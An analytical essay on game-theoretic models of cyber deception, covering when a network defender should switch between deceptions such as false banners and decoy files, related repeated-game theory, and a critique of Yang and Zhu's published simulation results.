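An attacker who understands the budget has options that Yang and Zhu's attacker lacks, such as waiting for a new deception to fade. Suppose he needs one more advance and has three stages left, and the defender has just activated the fading technique, so his chances of success at each stage are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If failure carries no penalty, he should try at every stage, and he succeeds with probability 0.93. If the first failure gets him expelled, he succeeds with probability 0.3 if he tries at once and 0.8 if he waits two stages. Waiting therefore helps only when failed attempts are dangerous and he has time to spare. The switching model includes neither a penalty for failure nor an option to wait.

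The attacker could also try to make the defender waste a switch. She infers his belief from his progress, so if he stalls on purpose, he would appear to have seen through a technique that he may never have suspected. If she replaces it, she can't use it again. Stalling takes time, so this trick suits an intruder who expects to stay for months better than one with only a few stages left.

### A known number of defensive actions

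Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, study a related model in which the attacker can respond and the defender can take at most L defensive actions. They first set out the game in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* (2022). Both players know l, the number of actions the defender has left. The defender takes the actions in a fixed order, from the mildest to the most drastic. In Hammar and Stadler's replica network, the seven actions are revoking user certificates, blocking suspicious addresses, dropping traffic that triggers alerts at each of four priority levels in turn, and finally closing the gateway to everyone, including customers.

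In this model, unlike the switching model, the attacker has more information than the defender. The defender doesn't know whether an intrusion is under way and forms a belief b from the alerts she sees. The attacker knows everything she knows, as well as the true state, and chooses when to start and end the intrusion. The defender incurs a loss for each step that an intrusion lasts, and also for acting when there is none.

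Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender has a best response of a simple form: act when b reaches a threshold α_l that depends on the number of actions left. The thresholds satisfy

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L,

so she demands stronger evidence as her actions run out. This holds against any given attacker strategy, provided that larger numbers of alerts point more strongly to an intrusion. (The formal condition is that the alert probabilities are totally positive of order 2.)

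The payoffs account for part of this pattern. Let R be the reward for acting during an intrusion, C the cost of acting when there is none, and I the loss from each step of an intrusion. Hammar and Stadler divide R and C by l, so both grow as the actions run out. A defender who looked only one step ahead would act if

bR/l − (1 − b)C/l > −bI, which means b > C / (R + C + lI).

If R and C are 10 and I is 5, she acts once the belief reaches about 0.18 when she has seven actions left, but waits until it reaches 0.4 when she has only one. The full solution also accounts for the future, including that her last action ends the game.

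The attacker also has a best response with thresholds, provided that the defender never becomes less likely to act as her belief rises and always acts when she is certain. He waits to start an intrusion until she is unlikely enough to act, and breaks it off if that probability gets too high. He can't provoke her into acting before he starts, because until then the alerts come only from ordinary traffic.

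Hammar and Stadler approximate an equilibrium by having each player repeatedly learn a best response to the other's current strategy and average it with the responses learned earlier. In the cyber warfare equilibrium, by contrast, only the defender responds to the other player's strategy.

The threshold result doesn't apply directly to switching between deceptions. Hammar and Stadler's strategies don't depend on the current stage, because their game has no fixed last stage. For a defender with ten stages, however, the deadline matters a great deal. Her techniques also have no natural order, and she can use each one only once.

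### A price for each change

In Zheng and Henger Li's moving target model, each switch has a cost instead of counting against a budget. The defender moves her system among several configurations, and the cost of a move depends on both the old and the new configuration. She commits in advance to a rule that gives the probability of each next configuration and the length of the next period between moves. The attacker knows the rule and notices each move immediately, but he has to guess the new configuration. If he guesses correctly, he breaks in after a random amount of time and keeps control until the next move.

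A simplified case shows the trade-off. Let there be n interchangeable configurations, which the defender chooses among with equal probability, so that he guesses correctly with probability 1/n. His attack takes anywhere from 0 to A days, each duration being equally likely. If she moves every τ days, with τ no greater than A, he controls the system for an average of τ²/(2An) days per period. Measure the cost c of a move in days of lost control. Her average cost per day is then

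τ/(2An) + c/τ,

and the best interval is τ = √(2Anc). With A = 10, n = 4 and c = 0.2, she moves every 4 days at a cost of 0.1 per day. If he always knew the new configuration, she would have to move every 2 days and would still pay twice as much. Unpredictability lets her move less often, and a move that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

*Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach* applies similar timing to decoys. In its model, the attacker's probability of identifying the real machines grows as 1 − e^(−κt), where t is the time since the defender last rearranged the network and κ is the attacker's learning rate. Each rearrangement resets this probability to zero. If κ is 0.1 per day and each rearrangement is as harmful to the defender as 0.2 days of full loss, the best interval is a little over 2 days. This assumes that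 the same decoys can fool the attacker after every rearrangement, whereas in the switching model each technique works only once.

Under Zheng's rule, the attacker can't provoke a switch, because the timetable doesn't depend on what he does. Since the defender won't react to him, the best attack in each period is also the best in the long run, and he has no reason to plan ahead. However, she also won't react when he is one step from the asset. Only the destination of each switch is secret. The announced periods give away the timing, which the careful attacker in the three-stage example was able to exploit.

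*Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) adds attackers with different skills. In one example, a mobile app can use any of three programming languages on either of two operating systems. If an attacker exploits only flaws in Android, moving the app from Java to Python on Android costs the defender something but doesn't affect the attacker. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's type assigns a probability to each type and minimises her average cost. The effect of deception also depends on the attacker's type, since a false banner does little against an intruder who never reads banners.

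Putting a price on switching also changes the three-stage example. When the deception lasts one stage, every switching time is equally effective, but a defender who waits until stage 3 needs to switch only if the attacker is exactly one advance away, which happens with probability 0.32. She gets the same protection for about a third of the expected cost. But if the attacker can work carefully, she has to weigh this saving against the risk of being predictable.

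### Resources that use may destroy

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when to use a resource that may work only once, such as a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon. A government that acts on a cracked code may reveal that it has cracked it, so it has to decide whether the current occasion is important enough. In Axelrod's worked example, the roll of a die sets the stakes. A player who uses the resource on every roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more earns $8.25, the best result, while waiting for a six loses $3 because the player has to pay to stay in the game.

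Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the idea to attackers who hold an undisclosed way into a target's computers. The resource has two survival probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next period if its owner doesn't use it. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if he does. If he uses it whenever the stakes reach a threshold T, its value V satisfies

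V = q(G + wSV) + (1 − q)wPV, so V = qG / [1 − wP + qw(P − S)].

Here q is the probability that the stakes reach T, G is the average stake when they do, and w is the discount factor. If a fair die sets the stakes, with w = 0.9, persistence P = 0.8 and stealth S = 0.4, the best threshold is three, which gives a value of 5.77. Using the resource every time gives 5.47, and waiting for a six gives 2.94. The best threshold rises with persistence, because the resource is more likely to survive a wait, and falls with stealth, because it is more likely to survive use. The threshold also rises when a few rare occasions matter much more than the rest.

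A deception technique fits this description with the roles reversed. The rule that each technique works only once corresponds roughly to a stealth of 0, and the assumption that unused techniques remain effective to a persistence of 1. With the same die and discount factor, the defender's best threshold is then five. But an intruder may find inactive decoys or read about the product that generates them, which lowers persistence. If persistence is only 0.5, the best threshold falls to two. The switching model leaves out this decay, so it may make saving a technique look safer than it is.

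An intrusion also has a deadline. Suppose the defender can use at most one technique per roll, each works once, there is no discounting, and she wants the largest total. Working backwards gives the lowest roll at which she should act:

| Rolls left | One technique left | Two techniques left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The defender becomes choosier about when to switch as her techniques run out, as in Hammar and Stadler's result, and less choosy as time runs out. With a fixed threshold, she would be too eager to switch early in the intrusion or too cautious near the end.

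Axelrod and Iliev compare their model with four historical cases. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably had low persistence, because it relied on four undisclosed flaws that someone else might find. It also had good stealth, and its makers used it early, which is the best policy in the model for such a weapon. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for higher stakes before it halted rare-earth exports during a dispute with Japan in 2010. China's control of the supply could have lasted for years, but once China had used it, importing countries invested in other sources. Axelrod and Iliev judged the stealth, persistence and stakes after the events, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

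These models are hard to apply to an intrusion mainly because their stakes are set from outside, like the roll of a die. A network defender's stakes depend on where the intruder is, and so on the intruder's choices and the defender's earlier deceptions. Axelrod and Iliev set aside stakes that depend on the past, though they say such stakes would matter over very short intervals, and they leave a game between two strategic sides to later research. Axelrod had already noted that a threshold rule need not be optimal in a broader class of models that includes Markov processes. Such a rule can fail in the software company example, where the last switch gains the defender more at the web server and at the developers' site than at human resources, which lies between them.

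## Exact results on using and hiding private information

Yang and Zhu describe the lower layer of their model as a one-sided information Markov game, in which only the defender knows the mode and may reveal it by acting on it. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out how a player in her position should balance using private information against hiding it in a long zero-sum game. Their theorem gives exactly how much that information is worth to her, and later work extends the result to information that changes over time.

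### A sensor on one of two servers

Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, presents an example whose payoffs fit the following story. A defender has a hidden sensor on server A or B, with equal probability, and only she knows which. Each day she watches one server and the attacker enters one. She records him, and gains 1, only if he enters the server with the sensor while she is watching it.

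| | He enters A | He enters B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor on A, she watches A | 1 | 0 |
| Sensor on A, she watches B | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor on B, she watches A | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor on B, she watches B | 0 | 1 |

The attacker loses whatever the defender gains. When the day ends, each side sees which server the other chose, but the attacker doesn't find out whether the defender recorded him.

If the game lasts one day, the defender should watch the server with the sensor. The attacker enters that server half the time, so she earns 1/2 on average. But he then knows where the sensor is, so if the game continues, he enters the other server from the second day onward. Her average total after ten days is still 1/2.

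She could instead toss a coin each day to decide which server to watch, so that he learns nothing from her choices. Whatever he does, he is in the server with the sensor half the time and she is watching it half the time, so she earns 1/4 a day, or 2.5 over ten days. In a very long game she can't average more than this. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) explain in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* that he would notice even a slight lean towards the right server, and her later losses would outweigh her short-term gain.

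### Hiding, revealing and hinting

With other payoffs she should reveal the secret. If each 1 in the table becomes −1, for example, she can avoid every loss by watching the server without the sensor, even though he works out where the sensor is.

Let p be the attacker's probability that the sensor is on A, and let u(p) be what the defender would earn per round if she ignored her knowledge. In the original example, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 at p = 1/2 and zero when he is certain. The concavification of u, written cav u, is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. It looks like a string stretched tight over the graph of u. Aumann and Maschler proved that, in both cases, her best average payoff in a long game is cav u(p), where p is the attacker's initial belief.

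The function u(p) = p(1 − p) is concave, so it equals its concave envelope and the defender should hide her information. With the signs reversed, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is negative between 0 and 1 but its concave envelope is zero, so she should reveal her information.

Sometimes the best policy is to hint. In another of Renault's examples, the two states are again equally likely, and the attacker has three actions:

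| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the defender hides the state, the attacker plays Right and she averages zero. If she reveals it, he plays Middle in state a and Left in state b, and she again gets zero. Her best plan is to choose a row at the start and keep to it, picking Top with probability 3/4 in state a and 1/4 in state b. An attacker who sees Top then assigns probability 3/4 to state a, and his three actions lose him 3, 1 and 1 on average. The least he can lose is 1, so she earns 1 a round. She earns the same if she picks Bottom.

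This technique is called splitting. The defender can move the attacker's belief to any set of values p_s, with probabilities λ_s, as long as their weighted average equals his current belief p. She does this by sending signal s in state k with probability λ_s p_s(k)/p(k), which here is (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4. Because of the averaging condition, if the attacker uses Bayes' rule and knows her strategy, she can make him more confident of something false on some occasions only by making him less confident of it on others.

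The same condition explains why she can't beat cav u in a long game. The expected squares of all the changes in p add up to at most p(1 − p), however long the game lasts, so in most rounds his belief must hardly move. But if it hardly moves, she is hardly using her knowledge, because she can earn more than u in a round only in proportion to how far her action shifts his belief. Over T rounds her average is therefore at most

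cav u(p) + M Σ_k √[p(k)(1 − p(k))] / √T,

where M is the largest payoff in absolute value. For the sensor this is 1/4 + 1/√T.

Finding cav u can be hard because it requires searching over all the ways to split a belief. Gilpin and Sandholm give an algorithm that approximates it to any chosen accuracy. For a fixed number of states, its running time is polynomial in the number of actions. The theorem also depends on averaging payoffs over time. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied other payoffs that depend only on the long run. The defender can still guarantee cav u, but in one of their examples the attacker can't limit her to that payoff, so the game has no value.

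Aumann and Maschler also covered attackers who see only a signal, such as whether an attempt succeeded. To hide the state from such an attacker, the defender must make each signal's probability the same in every state. At the software company, she can do this against an attacker who prepares for no deception. He advances with probability 0.3 if there is no deception and she matches his effort, or if she uses the banner or the decoy files and chooses a wrong effort that is higher than his. This lowers her stage payoff from 10 to 1 in the two deceptive modes and gives up most of the delay that the decoy files would have caused. Full concealment would also require equal probabilities across states against his other two efforts, but the published table lacks the entries needed to check this.

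### Games with few rounds

A secret is worth nothing after the last round, so a defender near the end has less reason to protect it. In the sensor game, let F_T(p) be her best total over T rounds. It satisfies

F_{T+1}(p) = max { min(P_AA, P_BB) + P(she watches A) F_T(p_A) + P(she watches B) F_T(p_B) }.

P_AA is the probability that the sensor is on A and she watches A, and P_BB is the same for B. The minimum appears because the attacker enters the server where she expects to earn less. His beliefs after seeing her watch A or B are p_A and p_B, and F_0 is zero. Starting from p = 1/2, the recursion gives:

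| Rounds | Best total | Average per round | First-round chance that she watches the right server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | anything from 1/2 to 2/3 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 0.32 | 4/7 |

With two or three rounds, an optimal plan for the defender is to pick a server at random with equal probability until the last round, then watch the right one. With four rounds, that plan has a payoff of 1.25, and she does slightly better by watching the right server with probability above 1/2 from the start. This moves the attacker's belief from 1/2 to 4/7 or 3/7, depending on which server she watches.

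Renault notes that the average payoff can never rise as the game gets longer. Over ten rounds it is therefore at most 0.32, and she can guarantee 0.275 by tossing coins until the last round. The general bound for ten rounds is much looser, at 0.57. That is more than she could earn in a single round, so the bound isn't useful for intrusions as short as those in the switching model.

### An attacker who doesn't know her strategy

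Bayesian updating requires an intruder to know the defender's strategy in every mode, which is unlikely in practice. Elon Kohlberg showed in 1975 that the uninformed player in Aumann and Maschler's game, here the intruder, has an optimal strategy that does not use beliefs about the state and so does not require this knowledge.

In the sensor game, the attacker tracks what the defender would have earned on average so far with the sensor on A and with it on B. He can calculate both averages because he sees which server she watches. He tries to keep each average at or below 1/4. If only A's average is too high, he enters B. If both are too high, he enters A with a probability equal to B's share of the total excess, so he usually avoids the server whose average is further above 1/4. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives a short proof that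 this kind of rule drives the excess to zero, whatever the defender does.

An attacker can neutralise the defender's long-run advantage without forming a belief about which deception is active. An experimenter who asked him where the sensor was might conclude that he had learned nothing. But he must know the payoffs in each state, and the guarantee is weak in short games.

The theorem also assumes that the defender knows the attacker's initial belief, but real defenders don't know what an intruder suspected when he arrived. Renault's survey reports an example by Sorin and Zamir in which only the uninformed player knows which of two initial beliefs is correct, and the long game has no value.

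### A secret that changes by itself

Now suppose that an automatic process may move the sensor overnight, and that only the defender learns where it is. The sensor stays on the same server with probability r. Renault (2006), in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, proved that such games have a long-run value, provided that the hidden state changes at random and neither player influences it. He also distinguished this case from that of a fixed secret, where using information reveals something that stays useful to the attacker, whereas what the attacker learns about a changing state goes out of date.

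At r = 1/2 yesterday's location says nothing about today's, so the defender can watch the right server every day and earn 1/2. At r = 1 the sensor never moves and she earns 1/4. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2005), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, found the value between these extremes for part of the range. For r from 1/2 to 2/3 it is

r / (4r − 1).

At r = 2/3 this gives 0.4. On the first day the defender watches the server with the sensor, which shows the attacker where it was. The next morning he believes the sensor is still there with probability 2/3. If the sensor has moved, she watches its new server. If it has stayed, she watches it with probability 1/2. This makes him indifferent between the servers, and she earns 1/3 that day. Whenever she watches the less likely server, his belief returns to 1/2, and she can use her knowledge fully the next day. She earns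 1/2 on two days in five and 1/3 on the rest. His best reply is to enter the server she did not watch the day before with probability 0.8.

The defender's strategy is greedy. She earns as much as she can in the current round while keeping the attacker indifferent, and ignores what he will learn. This is still optimal at r ≈ 0.759, where she earns 0.348. At r ≈ 0.907 she earns only 0.246, less than the 0.25 she could get by tossing coins, because the secret lasts long enough for the attacker to use what she reveals. *Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes a related case, in which a player who maximises her current gain reveals information that she later wishes she had kept private.

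A sensor's value depends on how predictable its changes are. A sensor that moves nine nights in ten has the same value as one that stays put nine nights in ten, because the attacker can predict either equally well. Renault's 2018 survey lists that value as an open question, but it must lie between 0.25 and about 0.35.

### A secret that costs a switch to renew

The automatic process renews the defender's secret for free, forever. A defender with a switching budget has to renew it herself, and only a few times. Suppose the sensor stays where it is unless she spends a switch, which places it on A or B by a new coin toss. She fixes the dates in advance, and the attacker knows them but not where the sensor lands. Each switch then starts a new sensor game, so the totals for a four-day intrusion follow from the earlier table:

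| Switches | Best total over four days |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.00 |

With one switch, the date makes no difference, since blocks of one and three days earn the same total as two blocks of two days. The defender's behaviour just before the switch matters more. She should watch the right server on the last day of each block, because the attacker can't use what he learns from it. Yang and Zhu's method misses this gain because it plans her behaviour in each mode as if no switch were coming, so she protects a secret that will soon be useless.

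A fixed number of switches also loses its effect as the intrusion gets longer. Two switches divide a very long game into three long games, each worth about 1/4 a day, so the average returns to about 1/4. Under the automatic process with r = 2/3, the average would stay at 0.4 however long the game lasts. A switching budget therefore matters mainly over short horizons, where the long-run theorems are least informative.

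At the software company, a switch also differs from a coin toss because the defender can't return to an earlier mode. Once the decoy files are the only mode left after the banner, she can hide only whether she has switched yet. An attacker who knows she can't go back and learns that she has dropped the banner can conclude that the decoy files are active.

One theorem does allow the informed player to change the state herself. *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller* (2008), also by Renault, proves that a long-run value exists if she knows everything her opponent knows and he can't influence how the state and his own signals evolve. The state could include the number of switches left, but an intruder's efforts affect how far he gets, which violates the second condition.

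### Treating the attacker's belief as the state

One-sided partially observable stochastic games are a more general class in which both players affect what happens. As Horák and colleagues define them, these games are zero-sum, and one player sees everything except the action the opponent is about to take, while the other gets only partial observations. If the defender is the informed player, the hidden state can include which deception is active, and her actions can include changing it.

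An attacker's history in such a game may be very long, but it affects the value of what remains only through his belief b. The analyst can therefore treat b as the state of a new game that both players can follow. The value of that game satisfies

V(b) = min over π_a, max over π_d of { E[r_d] + γ Σ P(a_a, o) V(b′) },

where o is what the attacker observes after choosing a_a, and b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule then gives him. The defender's strategy π_d appears twice, since it determines both her immediate payoff and how much he learns. She gives up some payoff now whenever the resulting beliefs are worth more to her later.

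The algorithms use the shape of V to bound it from above and below, because there are infinitely many possible beliefs and the value of each can't be listed in a table. If the attacker fixes a strategy, the defender's best payoff is an average over the states, so it is a straight line (or plane) as a function of his belief. Every such line is an upper bound on V. For a lower bound, the algorithm takes beliefs at which a payoff she can guarantee is already known and joins these points with straight segments. She can guarantee at least the payoff on each segment, because she can split his belief between the end points.

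Heuristic search value iteration starts from rough bounds of this kind. It simulates play from the initial belief toward beliefs where the bounds are far apart, solves a one-stage game there by linear programming, and uses the solution to tighten both bounds. It stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough. In the two-round sensor game, an attacker who enters servers at random limits the defender to a total of at most 1, and a defender who tosses coins guarantees herself at least 0.5. The search would narrow these bounds toward the true value of 0.75.

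*Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016) introduced the first algorithm for games of this type, to solve a problem in which pursuers look for an evader who always knows where they are. The game's value depends on the pursuers' positions and their belief about the evader, so the algorithm does not need to store past moves. Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to games in which neither side sees everything in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, and proved that their algorithm gets within any chosen ε of the solution in finite time.

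A switching budget fits into this framework without any new theory. At the software company, the attacker's belief needs only one probability for each of the five situations that can arise from the defender's switches. Switching becomes an ordinary move by the defender, and the attacker allows for it when he updates his belief, which he never does in the published model. If the defender can't see the attacker's past efforts, the problem falls into the wider class that Delage and colleagues treat, which is harder to solve.

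### Deceiving only when it pays

If an intrusion has few enough stages, linear programming can solve the whole game at once, as in the resource-allocation game that Pan and colleagues published in April 2026. An attacker moves across a four-by-four grid with two assets, and only the defender knows which one is real. The attacker initially believes that Asset 0 is real with probability 0.2 and Asset 1 with probability 0.8. At each of up to ten steps, the defender sends resources to one asset, and the attacker sees which one. The defender gains 1 each time she reinforces the real asset before the attacker reaches either asset, and loses 25 if he reaches the real one.

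If Asset 0 is real, she nevertheless sends her first resources to the decoy with probability 0.29. If Asset 1 is real, she sends them to the decoy with probability 0.16. When the attacker sees resources go to Asset 0, his belief that it is real becomes

(0.2 × 0.71) / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.16) = 0.53.

The defender then sends resources to Asset 0 whichever asset is real, so until the attacker reaches a fork, he still believes that Asset 0 is real with probability 0.53 and Asset 1 with probability 0.47. If he goes to Asset 0 from there, she gets −19 if it is real and 1 if it isn't. If he goes to Asset 1, she gets −25 if it is real and 4 if it isn't. Under his belief, her average payoff is about −9.6 on both routes, so he has no reason to prefer either.

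The defender deceives the attacker only because of what he would otherwise do, since her payoff includes no reward for misleading him. Her expected payoff is −16.68, compared with −20.6 if he knew which asset was real, so hiding this reduces her expected loss by 19%.

The paper's tests also show that an evaluation could easily miss this benefit. Against the attacker's equilibrium strategy, a defender who always reinforces the real asset also gets −16.68. Every other fixed alternative that Pan and colleagues tried, including always reinforcing the decoy, lowers her payoff by at most 0.2. Always reinforcing the real asset does badly only when the attacker notices that she is doing it, because he can then identify the asset from her first move. Her payoff then falls to −20.6. To measure the value of deception, an analyst has to let the attacker adapt to each of the defender's strategies.

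Such a game is hard to solve directly because the attacker's belief multiplies the defender's action probabilities, and that belief depends on the defender's earlier ones. The program avoids these products by using joint probabilities as its variables. In the one-day sensor game, the variables would include P_AA and P_BB, and the program would maximise a number ℓ that is no larger than either. Each is at most 1/2, so the maximum is 1/2. With more stages, the program has a similar set of variables for every possible history. Dividing one joint probability by another gives the defender's strategy, and the dual program gives the attacker's.

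Pan and colleagues keep the secret fixed throughout, but the same change of variables works for any finite zero-sum game in which both players remember what they have seen and done. One could model a switch as another action in the game tree. However, the number of variables grows exponentially with the horizon.

*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) solves this game with the roles reversed, so the attacker has a secret goal and the defender must guess which of two places to reinforce. The defender's equilibrium strategy is as simple as the uninformed player's in the sensor games. The defender reinforces the initially likelier goal with a probability equal to how much closer the attacker's latest move brought him to it than ever before, divided by the length of that move. If he travels two units and ends up one unit closer than his previous best, the probability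 is 1/2.

### When interests are not opposed

Bayes' rule doesn't depend on the payoffs, so the defender can still split the attacker's belief in a game that isn't zero-sum. But she may no longer be able to benefit from doing so. As Tomala explains, all the signals she sends in a given state must be equally good for her, or she would stop sending the worse ones. The concavification does not impose this condition.

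The attacker in the honeypot game withdraws from a machine if he thinks it is a honeypot with probability at least 0.4. Suppose that a fifth of the machines are honeypots and that the defender gains 1 whenever he withdraws from any machine. She would like to label all the honeypots and 37.5% of the real machines as suspicious. Two fifths of the labelled machines would then be honeypots, so he would withdraw from every labelled machine, or half of all machines. But if he responded to the label this way, she would gain more by labelling every machine. He expects this, so he ignores the label and attacks every machine.

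If the defender can publicly commit to the labelling rule before she learns which machines are which, the attacker can trust the proportions, and her best average payoff is again given by a concavification, here 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced this model, called Bayesian persuasion, in 2011. Software that assigns the labels by a fixed random rule might provide the commitment, though the attacker would need some way to verify the rule.

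According to Renault's survey, Simon and colleagues proved in 1995 that a long repeated game between two players always has an equilibrium, even without commitment, when only one player knows the state and both see each other's actions. In the equilibria they construct, the informed player sends a signal at the start, and both players then follow an agreed pattern of play and punish each other for departing from it. There can be many such equilibria with different payoffs, so a defender can't assign a single value to her secret. An intruder and a defender would also have trouble agreeing on a pattern.

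The published switching model would become zero-sum if it counted every stage payoff regardless of the attacker's beliefs and set the attacker's final loss equal to the defender's final gain. The exact methods could then solve it. The second change would also give the attacker a reason to want the critical asset. If the defender's actual costs or the attacker's actual aims make the game non-zero-sum, adding the switching budget to the state still describes the problem correctly, but these algorithms no longer solve it.

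## What the simulations show

Yang and Zhu tested their switching model on the software company's network in two ways. They first calculated the defender's expected total payoff at the start of an intrusion, for horizons of 5, 10 and 20 stages and budgets of 0, 1 and 2 switches. They then ran 200 random simulations of a ten-stage intrusion for each of several strategies and added up the defender's stage and final payoffs.

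In the calculations, a defender who used no deception and could not switch had a negative expected total. With only the banner, her total was positive over short horizons but negative over 20 stages, and the trend was similar with the decoy files. Longer horizons lowered the total in every case. A larger switch budget raised it, though under the recursion a larger budget can never lower it. In the random runs, a defender who started without deception and had one switch did best by activating the decoy files at stage 1 or 2. With two switches, the switching plan produced a higher total than evenly spaced switches.

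The introduction to the May paper gives a 25 to 50% reduction in the likelihood of compromise, compared with strategies that never switch. In September, Yang and Zhu claimed an improvement of at least 40% in total reward. Neither results section directly supports these percentages. The text gives no compromise rates or average totals, and it doesn't name the baseline for the 40%. A percentage improvement is also hard to interpret when the baseline can be negative. If a defender's total rises from −20 to 30, the gain is 50 points, but it can't be sensibly expressed as a percentage of −20.

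The two papers use the same payoffs, probabilities, horizons and budgets, and report the same comparisons, so they count as one test. The September paper adds attackers with biased judgement and a comparison with a well-known gambling paradox.

### More break-ins than the published numbers allow

In the September paper's ten-stage runs, the defender's total was negative every time without deception, more than half the time with the banner, and more than a quarter of the time with the decoy files. It was never negative with two well-timed switches.

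Stage payoffs are never negative, and the only negative final payoff is the −100 for losing the asset, so every negative total means that the attacker reached the asset. The claimed reduction of 25 to 50% may come from these frequencies, as the difference in percentage points between never losing the asset and losing it a quarter or half of the time.

The published probabilities don't produce so many break-ins. If both players match the mode at every stage, the attacker reaches the asset within ten stages 35% of the time without deception, 12% with the banner and 1.3% with the decoy files. Fooling the attacker should only lower these figures. For the defender to lose essentially all of 200 runs without deception, the attacker's probability of advancing would have to be about 0.7 per stage, but the table gives 0.3. For her to lose more than a quarter of the runs with decoy files, that probability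 would have to be at least 0.26, but the table gives 0.1.

One obvious explanation is that the simulated defender often failed to match her own mode, even though matching always earns her at least 5 more in the current stage. The other is that Yang and Zhu used a high probability for the case missing from their table, in which only the defender matches. An attacker who misjudged the mode would then advance faster than one who judged it correctly, so deception would help him.

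The planning results are easier to reproduce. The following table gives the defender's expected final payoff if the attacker knows the mode from the start and both players always match. The defender earns no stage payoffs because the upper layer doesn't include them once the attacker has recognised the mode.

| Mode throughout | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 35 | −24 | −89 |
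| False banner | 55 | 15 | −53 |
| Decoy files | 76 | 55 | 15 |

This table reproduces most of the published pattern, even though the attacker in it is never deceived. Values fall as the horizon grows, decoy files do better than the banner, and the banner turns from a gain into a loss by stage 20. The pattern follows from the assumption that each technique slows the attacker by a fixed amount even after he has seen through it, so it is not evidence that manipulating his beliefs works.

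Two entries in the table differ in sign from the papers. Yang and Zhu describe the value without deception as negative, but the table gives 35 at five stages. The attacker would have to advance almost half the time, instead of 30% of the time, to bring that value below zero. Yang and Zhu also report a negative value for the decoy files at 20 stages, where the table gives 15. This sign is more sensitive to the attacker's chance of advancing, since raising that chance from 0.10 to 0.12 would bring the value down to about zero. That would happen if the defender failed to match in one stage out of 25.

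The simulated attacker also isn't trying to reach the asset, because his payoffs don't reward him for advancing. An attacker who wanted the asset would reach it at least as often against the same defence, so even accurate compromise rates from these runs would understate the risk from such an attacker.

### Weak baselines

Yang and Zhu compare their plan with three kinds of simpler strategy: never switching, switching at a fixed stage, and switching at even intervals. One of the fixed-stage strategies activates the banner at stage 3. It performs badly, but it differs from the recommended plan both in its timing and in its choice of technique. The published probabilities make it possible to separate the two effects, again assuming that both players always match:

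| Deception over ten stages | Attacker reaches the asset |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| False banner from stage 3 | 17.8% |
| Decoy files from stage 3 | 5.5% |
| Decoy files from stage 2 | 3.5% |
| Decoy files from stage 1 | 2.2% |
| Decoy files throughout | 1.3% |

Using the decoy files at stage 1 instead of the banner at stage 3 lowers the risk by 15.6 percentage points. The better technique accounts for 12.3 of those points and the better timing for 3.3. Based on these numbers, a defender with one switch should turn on her strongest deception almost immediately, a strategy she could have guessed without a stopping-time model.

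The evenly spaced strategy is a still weaker baseline because it activates the decoy files first and then replaces them with the banner. With switches at stages 3 and 6, the attacker reaches the asset 11.6% of the time, about twice as often as if the defender had kept the decoy files. Beating this strategy mainly shows that a defender shouldn't swap a strong technique for a weak one.

A stronger baseline would be the best fixed timetable. With ten possible moments and two techniques, there are only 111 timetables, including the one that never switches. If the switching plan clearly beat all of them, its margin over the best one would measure what the defender gains by reacting to the attacker's position and belief, which is the reason for having an upper layer.

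### Losing games that win together

Yang and Zhu found that, over a horizon of 20 stages, each mode had a negative value when used alone, but the value was positive with one switch and higher with two. They compare this to Parrondo's paradox, in which a player wins by alternating between two losing games.

In the standard version, the first game is a coin toss that the player wins slightly less than half the time. In the second game, his chance of winning is slightly under 1/10 when his capital is a multiple of 3 and slightly under 3/4 otherwise. If he plays only the second game, he loses money over time because his capital is a multiple of 3 about 38% of the time. If he picks one of the two games at random each round, that share drops to about 35%, and he wins about 51% of rounds. The result is surprising because neither game changes and the player ignores his capital when choosing between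 them.

Much of the switching result has a simpler explanation. Each deception stops earning stage payoffs once the attacker recognises it, and a switch replaces it with one that still earns them. "Losing" also means less here than in Parrondo's games, where zero separates capital that grows from capital that shrinks. In the switching model, adding 100 to every final payoff would raise every value by 100, so the games would no longer look like losing ones, but the defender's decisions would stay the same. The decoy files may not be a losing game even without that change, given the value of 15 above.

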